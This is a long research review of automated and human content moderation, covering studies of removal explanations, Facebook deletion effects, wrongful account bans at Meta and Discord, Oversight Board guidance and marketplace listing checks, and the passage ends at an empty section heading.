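Researchers have compared removal explanations from bots and people since at least 2019, when Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*. According to their abstract, reproduced in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, explanations often taught users a community's norms, and offering them was associated with lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. This gives a subreddit with few volunteers little reason to type every explanation by hand, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally effective.

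However, moderators choose which users get an explanation. A moderator might write to a newcomer who has misread a rule but not to an obvious spammer, and the newcomer would probably have had fewer later removals even without the explanation. Statistical models can adjust for recorded differences, such as how often someone has posted before, but not for a moderator's hunch that a person is worth writing to.

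Departures can also make an explanation look more effective than it was. Suppose 20 of 100 users habitually break the rules, and an explanation teaches nobody anything but annoys 15 of those 20 into leaving. The share of rule-breakers among the remaining users drops from 20% to about 6%, so the explanation appears to have worked. This is plausible, since a blog summary of the research, *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, reports that explanations sometimes deterred people from posting again, while silent removals kept them active as long as they didn't notice.

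In a later Reddit study, the result depended on which users were counted. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) compared users who received guidance before posting with a control group. Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based moderation program, fell by 34.9%, and removals by moderators didn't clearly change. When the researchers counted only users who went on to submit a post, removals by moderators were 17.7% higher in the guidance group. Guidance had discouraged some people from starting a post, so the users who did post were not comparable with those in the control group.

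Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, found a way to separate the effect of a removal from the behaviour that led to it. They studied ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Someone who writes an abusive comment may be at their angriest just then and calm down whether or not a moderator steps in, so comparing their behaviour before and after a removal proves little. They could do this because about 40% of removals took human moderators more than two hours, and some users kept commenting after breaking a rule but before facing any consequence.

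The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. To see how behaviour changes with time alone, they matched each user with someone whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer. Rule-breaking fell right after the removal, and the matched users showed no similar fall, so the removal seems to have caused the improvement, at least in the next comment. The researchers found no such effect on swearing, persuasiveness or how much people took part. They could study only users who stayed, and people who had lost a comment left ChangeMyView somewhat more often than others.

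### Just above and just below Facebook's threshold

Researchers can't rely on moderators' delays when software acts at once. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) instead used the score thresholds at which Facebook acted. It drew on 412 million public comments that American adults wrote on Facebook in the summer of 2022, scored by a classifier for violence and incitement. (Cheng worked at Meta.) Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold unless the reader changed a setting. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and sent their authors a warning.

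Their method, called regression discontinuity, compares comments that scored just above and just below the threshold for deletion. If the threshold were 0.90, a comment at 0.901 and one at 0.899 would be about equally nasty, and the people who wrote them would be similar, but Facebook's software would normally delete only the first. Which side of the threshold such comments land on is close to random, so the comparison works much like a randomised experiment.

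The study used each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of the threshold and gave more weight to comments closer to it. It counted what the user did over the following days, fitted a line to the results on each side of the threshold, and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

One complication remains. Some comments below the threshold disappear anyway, for example after a user report, and some above it survive because another system exempts them. The jump in later behaviour therefore understates the effect of a deletion, and the researchers correct for this by dividing:

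effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour / jump in the chance of deletion

Suppose that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 10% to 60%, and that users just above it later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations. As a check, the team ran the same calculation on behaviour before the comment, which a later deletion can't have changed, and found no significant jump.

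The table gives the effects on people who hadn't recently broken the rules, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts written | Change in items hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| 14 | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.144 (−0.197 to −0.090) |
| 21 | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.196 (−0.270 to −0.123) |
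| 28 | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |

Users just below the threshold wrote an average of about 13 comments in the first week, and an average of 0.23 were hidden or deleted. Compared with this baseline, deletion cut later violations roughly in half and commenting by about a third. Much of the first week's drop in violations came from people commenting less, since a rough calculation from these averages shows that violations per comment fell by only about a quarter.

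Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the deletions deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting, because the drop in violations lasted while the drop in commenting faded. The first finding is well supported, but the recovery in commenting is less certain because the 28-day estimate is compatible with anything from ten fewer comments to six more. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, committed fewer violations afterwards too, although the 21-day result wasn't statistically significant.

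Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. Perhaps authors didn't notice, since Facebook warned them only when it deleted a comment. Because the warning came with the deletion, it is unclear how much of the deletion effect came from losing the comment and how much from the warning. The estimates apply only to comments near the threshold. They compare deletion with hiding, because Facebook's software would normally have hidden the comments that just escaped deletion.

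This is the best evidence here that an automated removal changes what people do. Every comparison was between two automatic actions, so the evidence doesn't show whether software does this better or worse than human moderators.

### Other people in the discussion

Removing a comment can also affect how other people in the thread behave. On Facebook, deleting a comment from a thread of up to 20 comments reduced later violations in that thread by 0.95, from the usual 1.5 or so. Most of the effect remained when the researchers left out the author of the deleted comment (0.88 fewer violations). Other users saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so they probably committed fewer violations because they no longer had a threat to answer. Deletions had no clear effect in longer threads.

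On Reddit, other users can read the explanation for a removal. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) followed r/AskReddit and r/science for 13 months, covering 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users. People who witnessed an explained removal later posted more and interacted more with others than similar users who hadn't. The researchers matched the two groups on past behaviour, but people who come across explanations may already be getting more interested in the subreddit, which matching might not pick up. If the effect is real, a public explanation benefits the community as well as influencing the offender, although the offender might prefer a private one.

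### Compliance and acceptance

None of these measures shows what users thought of the removal. Users can easily comply with a decision without accepting it as right or even fair. People obey parking rules they think are absurd because they don't want a fine, and a Facebook user who has just received a warning has a similar reason to be careful.

Users can also appear to comply by evading the software. The woman who uses a slur about herself might write it with an asterisk next time. The man with the car seat might leave out the model number to get his listing through, which would prevent buyers from checking the seat against the recall list. Both would appear in the data to have stopped breaking the rules, because every study here counts a violation only if a moderator or a program catches it.

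There is some direct evidence of the gap between complying with a removal and agreeing with it. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users for *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. In Zhou and colleagues' data, average compliance was above 75% even for harmful content. The two figures come from different users and measure different things, so the difference between them is meaningless, but it's hard to believe that most of the compliant users agreed with the moderator.

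The same caution applies to the finding that users behave better after a bot's message. In the experiments on stated trust, people trusted machines about as much as human moderators or less. Both findings can be true, since users may find a bot less fair and still carry on posting, perhaps because they see no point in being offended by it.

### When the removal was a mistake

Compliance is a bad outcome for someone whose post broke no rule, because they have stopped doing something they were allowed to do. None of the studies separates these users from the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues explicitly assume that moderators never remove permitted comments. The other large datasets record that a moderator or a program acted, but not whether the action was correct.

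Zhou and colleagues' labels work badly in such cases. If the woman in the example drops the word, she counts as compliant. If she stops posting, she counts as self-censoring, which is at least accurate. If she keeps using the word and the classifier keeps flagging it, she counts as resistant, even though the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

The Facebook result has a related weakness, because it averages the effects of deserved and undeserved deletions. Of the comments it deletes, the classifier is least sure about those just above the deletion threshold, so they probably include more mistakes than usual. If one deletion in ten were wrong and those users reacted angrily, the average could still show an improvement.

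The same method could isolate mistaken removals if independent reviewers reread a sample of comments on both sides of the threshold, without seeing the scores, and marked the permitted ones. Researchers could then compare only those comments. They would need a large sample, since permitted comments may be a small minority even near the threshold. Using successful appeals to identify mistakes would take less work, but it would leave out users who did not appeal.

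## What affected users report

Most participants in the experiments were bystanders, and platform records show what people did but not what they thought. Surveys and complaints come from people who lost a post or an account. But people choose whether to answer a survey or complain, and outsiders can seldom check whether the removal was wrong.

### A survey of Reddit users

Jhaver and colleagues avoided part of this problem by approaching users instead of waiting for complaints. Their script picked subreddits at random and took the newest post from each if it was less than 12 hours old. Once it had 10,000 posts, it waited three hours, checked which ones had disappeared, and privately messaged the people who had written them, with a link to the missing post. The team ran this process for seven days. Only 8.2% of the people contacted filled in the survey, and 907 of the 1,054 responses remained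 after the researchers discarded duplicates and careless answers. Four in five participants were male, 61% lived in the United States, and more than half were under 25.

When asked directly, 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair and 24% agreed. The figure of 18% who accepted the removal comes from a separate question, which people answered in their own words. Two of the researchers sorted 849 of these answers into themes, and one answer could fit several. In 37% of the answers, people said they didn't understand why their post was removed, and in 29% they expressed frustration. These shares probably underestimate how many people felt this way, because someone can be frustrated without mentioning it.

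Reddit doesn't automatically tell people about a removal, and 42% of participants found out only from the survey invitation. That may have added to the confusion, since the researchers presumably couldn't tell them the reason either.

Despite their low opinion of the removal, more people thought they were likely to post in the same subreddit again (about 43%) than thought it unlikely (34%). These are intentions stated within hours of the removal, so they don't show who came back.

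The low response rate could bias the results in either direction, because angry users may have been more willing to respond or too frustrated to do so. The researchers also didn't judge whether any removal was correct, and some participants described themselves as trolls who had expected their post to be removed.

### Explanations, rules and effort

The table shows how several factors were related to the two main answers. A value of 0.20 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the factor was associated with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in the answer, after adjustment for age, education, gender and history on Reddit. The values come from several statistical models, some covering only part of the sample, so small differences between rows mean little.

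| Factor | Removal seemed fair | Likely to post there again |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Learned something new from the explanation | +0.20 | No clear link |
| Thought the subreddit's rules were clear | +0.17 | +0.22 |
| Read the rules before posting | −0.31 | No clear link |
| Suspected beforehand that the post would go | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.12 | −0.14 |

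Explanations were linked much more strongly to perceived fairness than to plans to post again. Whether participants thought a person or a bot had sent the explanation made no detectable difference. Jhaver and colleagues suspect this is because moderators often paste in standard text, so human and bot explanations look alike. Of the participants who got an explanation, 29% couldn't say who or what had sent it.

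The link between explanations and perceived fairness on Reddit is more encouraging than the experiment's result, where naming a rule category did not make an algorithm's removal seem fairer. But the link may not be causal, because Reddit's moderators choose who gets an explanation, while the experiment assigned explanations at random. The finding about new information is more plausibly causal, because people who broke a rule without knowing it can learn from an explanation.

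The study's abstract reverses its finding about reading the rules. It describes users who read the guidelines as more likely to see the removal as fair, but the regression shows they were less likely to. The regression result makes sense. A user who never read the rules can easily admit the mistake, but one who checked them first and still lost the post will think the rule is vague or the moderator is wrong. Some of these careful users were surely right, and a correction process should reach them first.

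The effort put into a post matters for a similar reason. Nearly a third of participants had spent less than a minute on theirs and lost almost nothing when it was removed. One participant, who is autistic and had asked for advice in a disability subreddit, wrote that putting a message together takes her significant effort and that nobody would now see it or help. All the factors together explain about a third of the variation in perceived fairness and only an eighth in willingness to post again, so both depend largely on things the survey didn't measure.

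### Theories about unexplained removals

Users who aren't told why their content was removed come up with their own explanations. In 2018, Sarah Myers West surveyed people whose posts had been removed from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and described their "folk theories", or informal beliefs about how moderation works. She argued that moderation could educate users instead of punishing them if platforms helped them understand the removals.

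Jhaver and colleagues, who build on her work, found such theories on Reddit too. Users whose political posts were removed without notice often blamed the moderators' politics. One participant concluded that he was being punished for disagreeing with the moderators. Another thought moderators ignored him because he also posted in "edgy" subreddits. The survey could not test the moderators' motives, so either participant could be right.

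Meta faces similar suspicions. In Germany, Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reported in October that Meta was closing the accounts of organisations and individuals without a clear reason. The bans often affected queer and progressive accounts, and critics accuse the company of censorship. Meta says claims that it enforces its rules based on politics or activism are unfounded, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). A notice that identified the post and the rule would let both sides check the post against the rule, though it wouldn't settle the dispute.

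### More than 750 comments on one banned account

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, invited public comments in January 2026 on the permanent disablement of one Instagram account. It received more than 750 that met its terms, and most were from users writing about their own bans. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), many didn't understand the reason they had been given or believed it was wrong. Several other complaints kept coming up:

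- Meta had accused users of posting child sexual exploitation material, although they said they had never posted anything remotely like it.
- Strangers had taken over an account, and Meta then banned the owner.
- Users had received no explanation or couldn't appeal, and some had lost an appeal within moments of submitting it.
- Users couldn't download their own photos and messages.
- Meta Verified, a paid subscription that promises support at any hour, hadn't helped. Some people opened a new account just to buy it, and then lost that account too because Meta forbids banned users to create new ones.

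The comments are good evidence of what can go wrong. Hundreds of people in different countries described similar dead ends, and even users who broke the rules can reliably report that the appeal form didn't work. The comments are weaker evidence that the bans were mistaken, because people who broke the rules also have a motive to complain.

The comments are even weaker evidence of how common wrongful bans are. Board member Michael McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for entirely legitimate reasons. Dividing the 750 comments by that total wouldn't give a meaningful rate, since most people with a grievance never heard of the consultation. The comment period also closed on 3 February, before Meta announced its wider use of AI systems in March, so the comments can't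 show how well that expansion has worked.

### Income, archives and accusations

People who lose an account can lose several things at once, and for Camille Hanson the main loss was a business. She and her husband taught English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts her case, drawing on a New York Times investigation. Even a successful appeal wouldn't have compensated her for the sales she lost while waiting.

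Other people mainly miss their contacts and archives. In a comment published by the Oversight Board, a long-time Facebook user described losing years of messages with his wife. He guessed that an advocacy group he had run, defunct since about 2018, might have triggered the ban. Meta had given him no case number, so he couldn't refer anyone to the decision. Losing messages is the easiest harm to prevent, because a platform could let most banned users download their own messages even when the ban is right.

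Restoring a user's photographs is fairly simple, but the damage from a false accusation of child exploitation is much harder to undo. Diego Urbina was 19 when Meta told him that his account had broken its rules on child exploitation. He lost years of photographs, and Meta rejected his appeal within minutes, according to TechRound. Meta reversed the ban after the American broadcaster ABC7 asked about it, and a spokesperson said its teams had found that the account was removed in error.

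Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, faced the same accusation. Constantin reports that hackers had taken over her accounts. If the hackers posted the forbidden material, the classifier may have flagged the pictures correctly while Meta wrongly blamed Rodney for them. A moderator who saw only the pictures would then have confirmed the ban. To catch this kind of error, the moderator would need to see the login history, or at least read Rodney's explanation.

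Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. When users can't reach anyone, each of their other losses gets worse because they can't supply the one fact that would resolve the problem.

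Cases in the press are an unusual sample. Reporters pick sympathetic people with clear stories, and a call from a newspaper gets more attention than an appeal form. A reversal after such a call confirms one mistake, but the many users who never found a reporter are not counted.

### What the Oversight Board decided

The Board upheld the ban in the case before it. The account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, and staff there disabled the account after two rounds of internal escalation. Their decision has little in common with the rapid, apparently automated bans that the commenters described.

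Meta can disable an account after a number of strikes, which are penalty points for separate violations, or after a single violation that it considers egregious. The Oversight Board found the difference hard to follow, and two of Meta's pages differed on whether a 30-day restriction on creating content starts after five strikes or ten. On Instagram, the only restriction before a permanent ban was losing the ability to broadcast live. Many users never broadcast live, so for them there was effectively no step between a warning and a permanent ban.

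The Board then set out good practices for Meta and other platforms:

- **Notices.** Tell users promptly, in a language they understand, which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal. Keep this information available to them after the account is closed.
- **Automation.** Disclose the part that automation played in both the review and the penalty.
- **Appeals.** Let users give their reasons in writing, perhaps with labels such as news reporting or satire for claiming an exception.
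- **Human review.** Give priority to human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban.

The Board also considers an appeal ineffective if the same automated process handles the same information again. Letting users add a written statement addresses this, provided that whoever or whatever decides the appeal takes it into account.

Meta doesn't have to respond to these principles. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to respond to within 60 days. Some press reports, including Infobae's, still say the Board "recommended" the changes. The Board can't yet take appeals from banned users, although it hopes to handle more account cases.

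Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues propose in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that a person should review every permanent ban of an established account run by a human. They leave out other accounts because one spammer with a script can create hundreds per second, too many for any team to review. The distinction is sensible, but it requires the platform to know which accounts belong to real people, and the software may have wrongly banned a user because it mistook them for a bot.

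### Meta's reply

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that the company's new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Constantin reports that Roberts also said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

The point about older tools is a fair defence of the new ones. It also settles whether software was responsible in those five accounts, which users can rarely determine themselves. Most complainants infer it from how fast the decision came or how generic the message sounded. An appeal rejected within minutes was probably handled automatically, but a hurried reviewer using a template could produce much the same experience.

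The figures of 13% and 10% come from internal tests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Infobae found no independent check of the tests and no description of how Meta ran them, which languages they covered or what counted as a mistake. Even if the figures are correct, the number of wrongful bans could still grow. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the new tools make 87. If the tools handle 2,000 cases in the time reviewers take to handle 1,000, they make 174 mistakes. An average can also count a wrongly deleted comment the same as a wrongly deleted account, which does far more harm.

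Meta employees raised a similar concern in November 2026. According to Infobae, they told the Guardian that the systems often misread context, particularly in languages other than English, and that each failure affects more users because the software works so quickly. They also said that since staff cuts, even people who know someone at Meta find it much harder to get a decision reversed. The employees spoke anonymously and some may fear for their own jobs, but they can see what happens to an appeal better than users can.

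Nobody outside Meta can say whether wrongful bans have increased. According to Slashdot, the company said in 2025 that they had not, and that the volume of complaints did not indicate excessive enforcement. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in the whole of 2025. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), an account of the Guardian's report published by the news site bdnews24, overstates the rise by comparing 210 with 657, the group's total for all platforms.

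More people may simply have heard of Repro Uncensored. Infobae notes that the group counted only the incidents it could document, and that these don't show that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. The group's figures on appeals are more useful. Users reportedly appealed in 296 cases, but only 98 of those have a documented response, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of the responses.

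### Discord's admission

In July 2026, the chat service Discord gave an unusually full account of its own mistake. Its software compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and it had been flagging harmless pictures such as chessboards and screenshots of the game Minecraft. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended him for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

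Discord expects some false matches, so a member of its safety team is supposed to check each flag while the software temporarily blocks the user's uploads. A bug made the software ban the account instead. Staff then reviewed and cleared these accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place. The bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and another 200 in one weekend, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026).

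The reviewers noticed the false flags and correctly cleared the users, but the users stayed locked out because the decision didn't reach the part of the system that controlled the ban. More reviewers or better training would not have helped, but an automatic check for cleared users who were still locked out would have revealed the bug within days.

The case also shows that the number of complaints can be a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Discord apparently did not address more than 8,000 bans spread over about two months until some 200 users lost their accounts in a single weekend and the story spread online. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that Discord said it had restored everyone's account, but that a note other users attached to its post disputed this. The bug affected roughly one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly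 users, so a random survey of a few thousand users would probably have missed it.

### Faster help for prominent accounts

In October 2026, Meta admitted that it had mistakenly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action. The account was down for about 90 minutes. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) describes how the company's explanation changed. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that its "automated protections" had wrongly taken the account down. The software apparently reacted to suspicious activity, not to the content of any post, so a moderator who reread the group's posts would have found nothing to correct.

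Camille Hanson waited a week for an automated refusal, but Brazil's presidential candidates got a firmer promise from Meta. After President Lula's campaign accused the company of restricting his reach, the country's electoral court ordered it to treat both candidates equally. Meta denied favouring either side and blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that it listed 17 measures for the court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

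## Flagged listings on online marketplaces

A seller whose listing is wrongly flagged can lose a sale, or a whole business if the flag leads to a ban. There is less evidence about marketplaces than about social media, and most of it consists of individual cases and descriptions of moderation systems. There are few controlled studies of sellers or of the people who review listings.

### What a listing check has to establish

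A speech classifier works mainly from the words and pictures in a post, but a marketplace listing also has a category, a brand, a price and a seller with a history. These can matter more than the description. A designer handbag for $40 is suspicious mostly because of the price. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that judges whether a seller is fraudulent. The model gets the shop's name, company name and email domain, the categories it sells in, and the description and price range of a sample product. These instructions are for detecting fraud, but a check for prohibited items could use many of the same details.

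Software often can't tell whether an item is allowed, because the answer depends on the product's legal status or intended use. On its British site, eBay allows tobacco pipes that aren't meant for drug use, and lets only permitted sellers offer CBD, a cannabis extract. Airbags are even harder to assess. According to a document published by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, eBay requires approved sellers to certify that an airbag has never gone off and isn't under recall, and to identify the vehicle it came from. eBay then uses these statements to check the listing against its criteria, so a false one could let a dangerous airbag through.

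Listings are easier to review than speech in one respect. A moderator can't look up whether a slur was meant affectionately, but she can compare a car seat's model number with a recall notice in a few seconds. To do so, she needs the notice and a legible photo of the label, which the listing may not include.

### Blocking, hiding and penalising

eBay's software can block a listing before publication, remove it, or pass it to an investigator. eBay says it typically sends a message about its policy with an automatic block or removal. When an investigator confirms a violation, eBay explains the removal to the seller to the extent the law requires. The automatic message seems somewhat similar to the guidelines link that made an algorithm's removal seem less fair in the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues.

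Blocking a listing before publication protects buyers and lets a seller who mistyped a model number correct it at once. But if a wrongly blocked seller gives up, there may be no record of the mistake. eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026) reports that algorithms blocked 244.5 million potential violations of the rules on prohibited and restricted items in 2025, but it gives no figure for wrong blocks. If 1% were wrong, that would be about 2.4 million, although some could be repeat attempts by the same seller.

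eBay also reports that it blocked 98.2% of prohibited listings while sellers were creating them. That percentage can include only prohibited listings eBay knows about, so it doesn't measure recall. eBay's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, which covers its EU sites in 2024, bases its estimate of automated accuracy on appeals and on decisions the company reversed without an appeal. If a seller rewords a wrongly blocked listing until it gets through, the error probably won't appear in either.

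Under its policy, the second-hand fashion marketplace Depop can limit the visibility of a listing or a whole shop, remove an item, send a warning or educational material, record a violation, hold the seller's money, or suspend the account. Reduced visibility is the hardest to contest because a seller may notice only that sales have dropped. Depop promises to message sellers when it removes a listing or records a violation, but its policy doesn't mention a message for reduced visibility.

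Depop admits that it sometimes takes the wrong action, and says moderation is difficult because second-hand goods vary so much and people describe them in non-standard ways. It sets no time limit on appeals, while eBay gives EU users six months. If Depop overturns the decisions behind a permanent ban, its system reopens the account automatically, a step that a bug prevented at Discord.

### Mercari's keyword rules and trained models

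*Auto Content Moderation in C2C e-Commerce* (Ueta, Nagarajan and Sango, 2020) describes in unusual detail the system used by the Japanese marketplace Mercari, before large language models were common in moderation. The software screened listings, hid suspicious ones and alerted a moderator. Sellers of hidden items therefore lost selling time even if the moderator later cleared the listing.

Mercari began with keyword rules. These are quick to write, but someone has to anticipate every spelling, and sellers write "Nike" in capitals, in lower case and in two Japanese scripts. The company then added models trained on moderators' past decisions, using deleted items as examples of violations and the rest as examples of permitted goods. It ran more than 15 models, one for each banned topic, such as weapons or counterfeits. For every 100 violating items that the rules found, the models found another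 554.

Moderators could handle only so many alerts, so they set a daily maximum, K, for each topic. The team judged each model by its precision among the K items with the highest scores:

precision at K = violations among the top K items / K

If K is 200 and moderators delete 120 of the 200 items, precision at K is 60%. In effect, the size of the moderation team set the threshold. In a live test on one topic, a new model's precision was 23.2% higher, in relative terms, than the old model's. Ueta and colleagues don't give the underlying figures, so precision might have risen from 10% to 12% or from 70% to 86%. Without those figures, readers also can't tell how many permitted items the system hid.

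### Mistakes in the training data

Mercari's models, like Meta's software, could learn moderators' mistakes. For example, if moderators tend to delete genuine handbags as counterfeits when the photos are dark, the model will flag more handbags with dark photos, and each genuine one that a busy moderator deletes becomes another wrong training example.

Mercari probably also counted a flag as correct in its evaluation when a moderator deleted the item. If so, the evaluation would not reveal this problem, because a model that copied the moderators' mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them. The model can also learn from the opposite mistake, since a banned item that moderators left up becomes an example of a permitted one. Ueta and colleagues don't report whether any of this happened at Mercari.

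### Showing reviewers where the risk is

Moderators of shopping livestreams, in which sellers present products on camera, have to find a possible violation before they can judge it. A stream can last several hours. A company that worked with Tang, Wu and colleagues on *VideoModerator* (2021) cut each stream into hundreds of clips. Each of its moderators reviewed more than 10,000 clips a day, or about one every three seconds over an eight-hour shift.

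VideoModerator, another system that predates the current language models, marks risky segments on a timeline and colours them by the policy they may violate. It also groups similar frames, labels what the software has detected in them (a protected species of turtle, for example), and charts suspicious words from the transcript. The reviewer can jump to a segment and check it. Moderators at the company already had to attach a screenshot of the violation to their decision, to help the seller improve. Requiring a screenshot also seems a good safeguard against careless removals.

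In a pilot, 80 professional moderators used the timeline alone for five working days. They reviewed 22.1% more videos in a given time than the company's moderators had in the past, and their rate of missed violations was 81% lower. There was no control group working in the same week, so easier videos or the moderators' awareness of the trial could explain part of these improvements. The reported results also don't include how many permitted videos the moderators wrongly rejected.

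Tang and colleagues then compared the full VideoModerator tool with a basic video player in a laboratory study of 12 volunteers, only two of whom had done work related to moderation. The volunteers labelled 72% of videos correctly with VideoModerator, taking an average of 32.5 seconds, compared with 62% and 39.6 seconds with the basic player. Only five of the 20 videos broke no rule, so the study mainly tested whether volunteers could find violations, not whether they could correct wrong flags.

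The software had wrongly flagged one of the harmless videos, and volunteers spent longer on it with VideoModerator because they considered whether the flag was correct. Their accuracy was similar with the two tools. This is weak evidence, from one video and 12 people, but it suggests that showing reviewers what the software flagged can help them find violations without helping them reject false alarms. False alarms would be common in practice. In a separate test on about 100,000 real videos, the models that produce the risk marks were only about 35% accurate, although the filter that selected videos for review caught 99.5% of those with abusive or explicit content.

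Searches found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 with listing reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a general survey of moderation, describes language models that pick out the relevant policy clauses for a moderator. It also suggests that a model could check a moderator's written decision for vague reasoning or misunderstandings. Listing reviewers could use both tools, particularly if the first also retrieved recall notices.

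Some recent e-commerce research tests models on verdicts without explanations. In one test from *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multilingual and Multimodal E-Commerce* (2025), a model gets a list of forbidden goods and a shopper's search query, and must answer only 1 or 0. That may be enough for an automatic filter, but it gives a human reviewer no reasoning to check.

### The antique tablet machine

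Cassie Labelle had sold vintage finds on eBay for more than 20 years when she listed a cast-iron "tablet machine" from the 1880s in July 2024. Morton (2024), in *eBay Pill Press AI Dragnet Permanently Suspends 20 Year Seller In Error*, bases this account on Labelle's posts and doesn't include eBay's side. The machine sold in August. A few days later, eBay told Labelle that the machine violated its policy on pill presses, and she decided never to list anything like it again.

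eBay suspended her for seven days in late August and banned her permanently in September, both times over the same listing. She had 1,500 items on sale and $900 in her account. After three weeks of calls, she learned that eBay had denied her appeal. It approved the appeal only after she had posted on X about the ban. It then sent her two more violation notices for the ended listing before restoring her account.

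The software had classified the item correctly. The Australian version of eBay's *Pill press, die and mould policy* bans tableting machines "in any form", with no exception for antiques or broken ones. A moderator deciding only whether the item was a tableting machine would have upheld the removal. Labelle objected that a broken "shelf sitter" couldn't make drugs, but a moderator would need discretion or a narrower rule to act on that objection. Amazon had a narrower rule in 2020, when it expressly banned presses that imprint a drug's name or number on a pill, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Banned Items on Amazon.com*.

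eBay had little freedom to relax its rule. Earlier in 2024 it had agreed to pay $59 million to settle US government claims about thousands of pill presses and encapsulating machines sold through its site (DEA's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* (2024) is the official announcement). The company denied wrongdoing. FDA Law Blog's *Stop the Presses! DEA and DOJ Fine eBay for not Reporting Sales* (2024) lists a continued ban on any pill press or tableting machine among the terms.

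Under further terms of the agreement quoted in Morton's *Stricter Rules Ahead*, eBay must every quarter report the sellers it suspends under the policy, and may ask the government for help when it is unsure whether an item qualifies. An exemption for antiques would therefore probably need the government's consent. But none of the quoted terms requires a lifetime ban for one honest mistake, so eBay seems to have had more discretion over the penalty than over the listing.

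The repeated penalties look like a separate fault. If Labelle's account is accurate, eBay treated one violation as several. An automatic check that each new penalty concerned a new listing would fix that, but a better classifier or a narrower rule would not. A person reviewing the ban could also have caught the mistake if they could see the listing number and date behind each penalty.

### Dried fish and saris on Facebook

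Rahman, Haque and Sultana (2024), in *'DAIEM'*, interviewed 37 people involved in informal online selling in Bangladesh, three of whom described automated content warnings. One trader posted close-up pictures of *shutki* (dried fish) on Facebook and received a warning about "prohibited items" and "potentially dangerous goods", although he wasn't sure of the exact wording. His other posts then reached fewer people for several days.

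The trader guessed that Facebook had mistaken his dried fish, *shutki*, for an unregulated food item. If the software failed to recognise the fish, a moderator who knew the food could correct the flag, and labelled pictures of *shutki* could prevent similar mistakes. If Facebook's rules do prohibit selling food in this way, the flag was correct and the trader needed an exception or a different rule. The warning, as he remembered it, was too vague for him to tell whether the software or the rule was the problem. The drop in his reach might have been a penalty or a coincidence, since other sellers in the study said that even a short break from posting could reduce their reach.

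A clothing seller's case looks more clearly like a wrong classification. She said that Facebook had flagged her pictures of people in colourful saris as nudity or sexually suggestive content two or three times. If she described the pictures accurately, the rule was fine and the software misapplied it. A human reviewer could have undone the flags, though one who had never seen people wear saris might have upheld them. Three accounts are too few to show how often this happens, and none includes Facebook's explanation.

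### Banned items that stay on sale

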